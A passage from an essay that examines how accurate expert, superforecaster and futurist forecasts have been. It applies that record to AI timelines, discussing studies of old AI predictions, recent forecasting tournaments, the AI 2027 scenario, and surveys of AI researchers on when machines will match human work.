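The project also had volunteers work in teams or trade on prediction markets. According to AI Impacts, teams of ordinary forecasters beat a simple average of individuals by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. If these gains multiply, the superforecaster teams had errors 40 to 50% smaller than the simple average.

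Averaging can itself be improved. The project's best formulas gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result away from 50%. A common way of doing this turns an average forecast p into

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason for saying 70%, somebody who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. But if all ten have read the same report, the formula just makes the group overconfident.

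People often credit superforecasters with more than the evidence supports. According to the publisher's description of Tetlock and Gardner's book, superforecasters outperform professional intelligence analysts who have access to classified data. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of this evidence, first credited one such result to superforecasters, but now credits it to the Good Judgment Project's best aggregation method. The review also mentions a later tournament in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the official team of top forecasters.

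For dating superintelligence, the most useful question is how quickly superforecasters lose their advantage as they forecast further ahead. Open Philanthropy's review reproduces a chart from the project showing how well forecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. Mellers and colleagues similarly reported that superforecasters discriminated about as well 300 days ahead as other forecasters did two or three months ahead.

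Muehlhauser thinks the chart is compatible with forecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer ranges. That is possible, but the forecasts made 375 days ahead come only from questions that stayed open for more than a year, and those questions may have been easier than the rest.

### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock had also asked two small groups of experts, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, much longer-range questions. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts from both years after the 25-year forecasts from 1997 resolved in 2022.

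The researchers counted people as specialists if they had made a career of the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. That gave them fifteen specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. They treated everyone else as a well-educated generalist. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Subject and range | Always predict no change | Always predict the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
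|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is a hard benchmark to beat because it uses the actual share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The specialists on nuclear weapons still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, while generalists had given 52%. Specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

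One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. This was a very good forecast of when a government would manage something technically difficult.

Specialists on borders had no such advantage over generalists, though they did beat both mechanical rules. They had given the border changes that occurred within 25 years an average chance of 37%, compared with the generalists' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the underlying science. Physics and engineering determine what a country needs for a bomb, so someone who knows the requirements can see which countries are close to meeting them, but no comparable theory explains when a province will break away.

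The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They looked for things that change in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years, which ruled out questions that were too hard or too easy. Nobody could name the American president 25 years in advance, so asking would only support the sceptics' view. Asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would be no more useful, because everybody would get it right.

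Questions like these are easier because the forecaster doesn't have to follow a long chain of events. She only has to estimate how risky each case is and let the risk add up. If f is the chance of a change each year, and f stays the same, the chance of at least one change in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A country with a 2% chance each year of testing a bomb has a 40% chance of testing one within 25 years. If a forecaster thinks the annual chance is 3%, she will say 53%. That error matters but isn't disastrous, because it doesn't compound as errors in a weather forecast do. The method stops working if the annual chance jumps, because she has assumed that the causes of change will stay roughly the same.

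Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study can prove little. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, so the specialists' success depends on those three cases. They also admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions about a calm period. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that forecasts 25 years ahead are always worthless.

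The study also shows how much a good record can depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while generalists gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. The researchers calculated that if war had broken out in that period, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Forecasters may do well in ordinary decades partly because they expect nothing unusual to happen.

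### Economists and social scientists

Economists can check their forecasts against official statistics every few months, so they get far more practice than Tetlock's nuclear specialists. Yet Gardner and Tetlock refer to economists' "nearly perfect failure to predict recessions". In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period that included 153 recessions. In April of the year before, the average private forecast had predicted only five of them. Forecasters usually expected a recession year to differ from other years, but they underestimated how bad it would be until the year was almost over. Governments and international bodies did no better, since their forecasts were almost identical to the private ones.

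This result is damning, but it measures something narrower than it seems to. Recessions happened in roughly a tenth of those country-years, so a rule that never predicted one would have been right about 90% of the time. An economist who thinks there is a 30% chance that the economy will shrink by 2%, and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%, will publish an average forecast of 1.5% growth. If the recession happens, she will be counted as having missed it, even though she gave it a 30% chance. Her average doesn't show that risk, just as the median of an AI timeline doesn't show how likely much earlier or later dates are.

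The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, tested forecasts from its own field in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and predicted each measure month by month for a year. In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts with newer data. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models, which either repeated the historical average, assumed a random walk from the latest value or extended a linear trend. They also did no better than the average forecast of 802 members of the public.

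Teams tended to be more accurate if they had published research on the subject, combined several disciplines, used simple models or relied on past data. The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people's moods were difficult to predict, but the simple models were tested over the same period.

### When new technologies arrive

None of these studies covers forecasts of when a technology that does not exist yet will be built. Futurists have made such forecasts for decades, but Muehlhauser, who examined old ones for the foundation Open Philanthropy, mainly concluded that we can learn very little from them.

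Vagueness is the most common obstacle to checking these forecasts. Open Philanthropy's review quotes a forecast from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count as a high-IQ machine. Even when a forecast is clear, the statistics needed to check it may no longer exist. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration, and there is usually no baseline for judging whether the questions were easy. Most of these forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check the results.

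Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study from Carie Mullins, an analyst who had helped score a large set of technology forecasts. Mullins collected more than 400 long-range forecasts from serious documents published after about 1965 and compared their success rate with that of random guesses. But the scoring treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in a particular year. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that would make up the deep-space communication stations in 1985. The antennas were already in place in 1972, so the study marked the forecast as wrong by 13 years. Many forecasts that something would *not* happen by 2000 received a timing error of zero, even though they did not predict a date for any event. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, though he thinks other researchers could rescore the collection.

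Some of the forecasts in the collection were impressive. One from 1980 expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. One from 1972 expected carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. Both quantities change slowly, as does the spread of nuclear weapons. But two good examples prove almost nothing, and Muehlhauser complains that optimists and pessimists about forecasting both list only the examples that support their view.

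Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this problem by choosing the forecasters first. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he had the consultancy Arb Research collect and score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky thought the overall record was respectable, given that the three had mostly made their predictions casually. He argued only that nobody had shown that people can't reliably predict technology decades ahead, and did not claim that they can.

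Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), he scored a wider group of well-known futurists, found that most were wrong far more often than right, and argued that the scoring Karnofsky relied on was too generous. He also thought that those who did well knew their subject in detail and had learned from past errors. The dispute is hard to settle because it is largely about how to score vague predictions. Neither side could calculate a Brier score, because futurists seldom give probabilities. Neither had a baseline to show how difficult the predictions were, and getting half right would be impressive for a list of unlikely inventions but poor for a list of things already in development.

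### Where experts beat a baseline

| Forecast range | Subject | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year, mostly | World events | Superforecasters | Clearly beat chance and ordinary forecasters |
| One year | Social attitudes and moods | Social scientists | No better than simple models or the public |
| The following year | Recessions | Economists | Foresaw 5 of 153 |
| 1 to 2 years | Politics and economics | Specialists | Just beat chance |
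| 3 to 5 years | Politics and economics | Specialists | About the same as chance |
| 10 and 25 years | Changes of borders | Specialists | Beat simple rules but not generalists |
| 10 and 25 years | Spread of nuclear weapons | Specialists | Beat simple rules and generalists |
| Decades | New technologies | Futurists | Disputed, with no baseline |

Forecasts of the same thing get less accurate over longer periods, but accuracy depends more on the subject than on the period. The nuclear specialists' forecasts for 25 years ahead had a Brier score (lower is better) less than half that of a rule that always predicted no change, whereas economists missed almost every recession a year ahead. Forecasters seem to do best where the causes change slowly and an informed person can observe them.

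Qualifications add little to forecasting accuracy in politics or economics, where an attentive newspaper reader predicts about as well as a professor. Specialist knowledge helps in fields with solid principles, such as nuclear engineering. A good record on past questions is a better sign of accuracy than qualifications or specialist knowledge, at least for short-range forecasts.

So premise 2 is too sweeping. Experts are often bad at forecasting complex systems and nearly always overconfident, but they beat simple rules on some questions decades ahead. Superintelligence resembles the spread of nuclear weapons in that specialists can watch companies collect the chips, money and researchers they need. But the nuclear specialists knew exactly what a bomb required, since five countries had openly built one, whereas nobody knows what superintelligence requires. In that respect it is closer to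 the inventions that futurists tried to date, where the evidence for expert accuracy is worst.

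## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI for about seventy years. More recently, forecasters have put probabilities on smaller events, such as an AI reaching a certain score on a maths test by a certain year. Enough of those dates have passed, and enough forecasters have changed their minds, to test premise 2 on AI forecasts.

### The first predictions

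AI's founders expected quick results. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* recounts that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund ten men for two months. They told the foundation to expect "a significant advance" in areas such as language use and self-improvement.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. I. J. Good was more careful, judging it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before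 the end of the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, his Brier score was 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have received for a forecast of 50%.

These men may not have spoken for their colleagues. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a survey from the early 1970s by the computer scientist Donald Michie, whose respondents split fairly evenly between about twenty years, about fifty and more than fifty. Most of them did not share Simon's optimism, but people remember Simon and Minsky because bold forecasts make better magazine articles than cautious ones.

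### Counting the old predictions

The best-known study of such predictions is *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date. Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the 50% year if it was given as a probability. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median respondent's date. He did not adjust the date when a prediction concerned superintelligence or something slightly below human level.

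These rules involved some guesswork. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which reworks the same data, the rules could place predictions of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people who made them probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years, so most of them will be badly wrong whenever AI arrives. Their data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. There was more support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work sound important but late enough that they may have retired before anybody can check. About a third of the predictions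 labelled as expert put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

The study's most damaging claim, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, and it left out experts who argued from a model. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

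| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the samples are tiny. The table doesn't show who was right. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they understand it better, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon.

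AI Impacts removed surveys, duplicates and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. All six made before 1980 were for a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. That would happen by chance only one time in 64, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also found that people making public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people answering surveys.

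Armstrong and Sotala emphasize that 15 predictions that had already failed placed AI about as far in the future as the other predictions did. But by 2012 a prediction could have failed only by giving a date that was too early, so the 15 couldn't include any whose dates were too late.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

Later forecasters gave probabilities and firm deadlines, so their forecasts are easier to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

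Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends, where such rules do well. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

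On AI both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

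Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, so the Olympiad result alone would not prove much. The other three results support the same conclusion, but they are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better scores on AI may therefore reflect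 enthusiasm for their own field as much as knowledge.

The experts were also an unusual group. In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one person noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from AI very seriously.

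Another contest produced a similar result. From 2021 to 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would score on several tests, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

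These forecasters had earned their reputations on elections and wars, where it is usually safest to predict less change than the news suggests. That habit may have made their forecasts about AI less accurate.

### Too slow on tests, too fast on other things

Forecasts about AI have been too low in some cases and accurate or too high in others. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, which ranged from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions after the release of ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on tests but overestimated progress in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, the AI economy.

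Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior and had some experience of AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
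| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast the test results well, guessing too high on some and too low on others, but actual revenue was nearly twice their forecast. That underestimate is striking from such enthusiasts. Some may have started from an out-of-date figure, because the survey gave them OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that assuming fast growth from the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion.

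In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about eighteen months of forecasts from a later period with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

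Todd also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Of the formal forecasts he reviews, the two that missed his stated range predicted much slower progress than occurred. He was closer on METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. He expected it to reach six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track. Most forecasters expected three hours, which AI reached in April. He and most other forecasters also rightly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

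Some of Todd's errors came from hedging between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. The hedge was sensible but almost bound to be wrong, because progress would probably follow one trend or the other. He also notes that he thought in percentage points when he should have thought in doublings, in which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

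Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to revisit, and eighteen months is a short time. But the largest forecasting error in his review does not depend on his scoring. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

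In September 2026 an OpenAI model seems to have solved one of them, although mathematicians may take years to validate the proof. Two months later, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People can argue about whether a proof with a human partner counts, but 2054 was a poor forecast either way. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody can predict the date of a solution, because solving it takes insight as well as steady work.

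Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. He was largely right that AI would learn to read scans, but it did not replace radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now calls the prediction "way early" and gives two reasons. Cheaper scans led hospitals to perform more of them, so the work did not shrink. He had also based his picture of the profession on one former student, who disliked people and spent his days reading scans.

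### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is probably the most famous recent forecast that looks too fast. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises how AI agents in the story improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research sharply, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

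*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, had earned some credibility with a 2021 essay about the next five years of AI. The Astral Codex Ten post says he got nearly everything right, although its author helped write *AI 2027* and is hardly impartial. Among the misses it lists, the United States restricted chip exports and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy well over a year before Kokotajlo expected. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

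Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario gives AI ten months to reach some score and AI takes twenty, the pace is 50%. Across all their numerical predictions for 2025, they put the pace at about 65%. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to roughly 75%. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90%.

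Some predictions were much less accurate than average. In the story, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation months later than predicted, and AI sped up AI research less than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

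If events move at a constant fraction r of the predicted pace, something forecast to happen in d years takes d/r years, so the delay grows with d. The story puts superintelligence about 2.75 years after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 4.2 years and arrive in the summer of 2029. At 75%, it would take 3.7 years and arrive at the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allow for the slower growth they expect in computing power and research staff, and they put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

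Newer data conflict on whether AI is progressing as fast as *AI 2027* forecast. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. He puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's own staff had not expected it. In figures from OpenAI, however, Naam found that the length of real research tasks AI could manage grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied. Both may be right, since AI could speed up research considerably by handling thousands of short tasks while still failing at long ones.

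### Why good forecasts should not drift

Most forecasts of superintelligence can't be scored, but people can check how forecasters change their minds. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and you expect that next year's news will persuade you to say 60%. Then you should say 60% now. More precisely, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to hold each of them:

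P(today) = P(good news) × P(event, given good news) + P(bad news) × P(event, given bad news)

If there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough that would raise your forecast to 80%, and a 75% chance of an uneventful year that would lower it to 40%, your forecast today should be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. Next year you will probably lower it by 10 points, but you might raise it by 30. A good forecaster may therefore make several small changes in the same direction, but over many forecasts the upward and downward revisions should cancel out.

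The rule applies to probabilities, not medians. Ann, who thinks superintelligence has the same 6.7% chance of arriving every year, will always give a median of ten years from now until it arrives. She is following the rule, even if people accuse her of changing her forecast to avoid being wrong. If a year passes without superintelligence, her probability that it arrives by the original ten-year deadline falls from 50% to 46%, and if it arrives during that year, the probability rises to 100%. Weighted by their chances, these average 50%. Repeatedly predicting superintelligence in twenty years therefore doesn't prove that AI researchers were irrational. Someone who assumed a constant yearly chance and had a twenty-year median would have given about an 18% chance of waiting more than fifty years.

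Elon Musk has less of an excuse for his mistaken forecasts. For most of the past decade he has said, often with great confidence, that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. If he really thought each forecast was 90% likely to be right, he should have expected only about one in ten to be wrong.

Forecasts on Metaculus, by contrast, moved earlier. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that the community's date for the first general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the page, interpret this as forecasters being repeatedly surprised. That may be true, but the figures contain only two revisions, which would go in the same direction half the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The forecasters taking part also changed between those years, so some of the movement may have come from newcomers.

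Revisions by other groups strengthen the case a little. 80,000 Hours found that several had moved their dates earlier, and LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* shows that, within nine months, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact. But all of them were reacting to much the same news. Anyone convinced that these groups always move too little has reason to adopt an earlier date than theirs now, rather than wait for their next revision.

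The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When its members published their scenario, they called 2027 the most likely year for it, but their medians were already later. By January 2026 they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Later in 2026 they moved to earlier dates again, and by November they thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027.

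Forecasters who never move their dates later are hard to trust, so the direction of the revisions that critics mocked is less worrying than their size. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly until the question resolves, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if she starts at 50%. A change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so she should expect to make only about six changes of that size before she knows the answer. A forecaster who changes her estimate that much every quarter is probably overreacting to the latest model. The project's members have not yet revised their dates often enough to show whether they overreact.

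### Whether errors on tests carry over to superintelligence

Forecasts seem to have put big, distant milestones too early and AI's test results too late. The Millennium problems are an exception, a distant milestone that the researchers put about 28 years too late. Forecasts that put superintelligence too late also can't be proven wrong until it arrives.

The difference between a test and a job explains more of the pattern. Simon and Minsky predicted that machines would do everything a person does, and Hinton predicted that they would do everything a radiologist does. A test covers only the parts of the work that someone could write down and mark, and AI companies can train their models for those parts.

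How far forecasters should shift their dates depends on how much of the route to superintelligence the tests cover. Todd expected AI to master FrontierMath in about five years, and it took about one. A forecaster who made similar errors might have expected superintelligence in 25 years. If everything is happening five times as fast as she thought, it will take 5 years. But perhaps she had allowed 10 years for AI to master the skills that tests measure, and another 15 for everything else. If only the first part is happening faster, it will take 2 years instead of 10, and the total will be 17. She should bring her date forward in both cases, but test scores can't show whether to expect superintelligence in 5 years or 17.

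Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for work, and developers can't inflate it by training a model to pass a test. It grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, which suggests that forecasters underestimated not only test scores. The limited change in the labour market and Naam's data on long research tasks suggest a smaller shift than revenue does.

Picking the forecasters who have been most accurate so far would not give us a reliable date for superintelligence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views on long-term risks. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate in their 2025 predictions as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about how AI will score on tests next year and still disagree by decades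 about superintelligence, if only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it.

The tournament's superforecasters also gave transformative AI a much lower chance than one model produces from their own forecasts. They put the chance of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 3.75% by 2070. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts their forecasts of several inputs to AI progress into a model built by Epoch AI, which gives 53%. The experts' own forecast was 16%, and the model gives 65% with their inputs. The model may be wrong, and the superforecasters were entitled to distrust it, but after giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years, they should have been hesitant to give only 3.75% to something with almost half a century to happen.

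Another of the tournament's questions, due to be resolved in 2030, is much closer to superintelligence. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

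## Timelines that rest on surveys and forecasting platforms

Premise 3 is that published timelines rest on expert judgement. This is true of surveys and forecasting platforms, but the date that newspapers quote is usually one that researchers calculated from hundreds or thousands of answers, not one that any expert gave. It can move by decades depending on how the researchers worded the question.

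### From answers to a date

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers and has completed four since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted researchers who had recently published at any of six leading AI venues and paid those who took part. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, responded.

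Their best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence, which will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. They also had to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science, so the result is a conditional forecast, like Lifland and colleagues'.

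Each respondent supplied three points on the curve F(t). Half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fitted each person's points with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw survey answers. Among people who gave years, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these well, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. It fits other answers badly because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and each person gave three points. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it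 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through every point, but they barely changed the overall result.

To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues took the mean probability for each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Averaging people's dates instead would not have worked, because a few respondents gave extremely large numbers. On a related question about automating every occupation, the mean wait for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

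Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that it is better. If three researchers put the chance at 1%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 27% and the median is 20%. Readers can't see from either number how much the researchers disagree. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100, he found one big cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average in the middle is close to hardly anyone's estimate.

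### All tasks or all occupations

The 774 people who answered the occupations question gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans by 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

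This gap also appeared in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Researchers expected to wait 122 years for an even chance that all labour would be automated, but 45 years for an even chance that machines could do all tasks.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether respondents expect people to build AI that does everything better than humans and then wait several generations to use it. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap between the two forecasts, because respondents were instructed to consider only feasibility in both questions.

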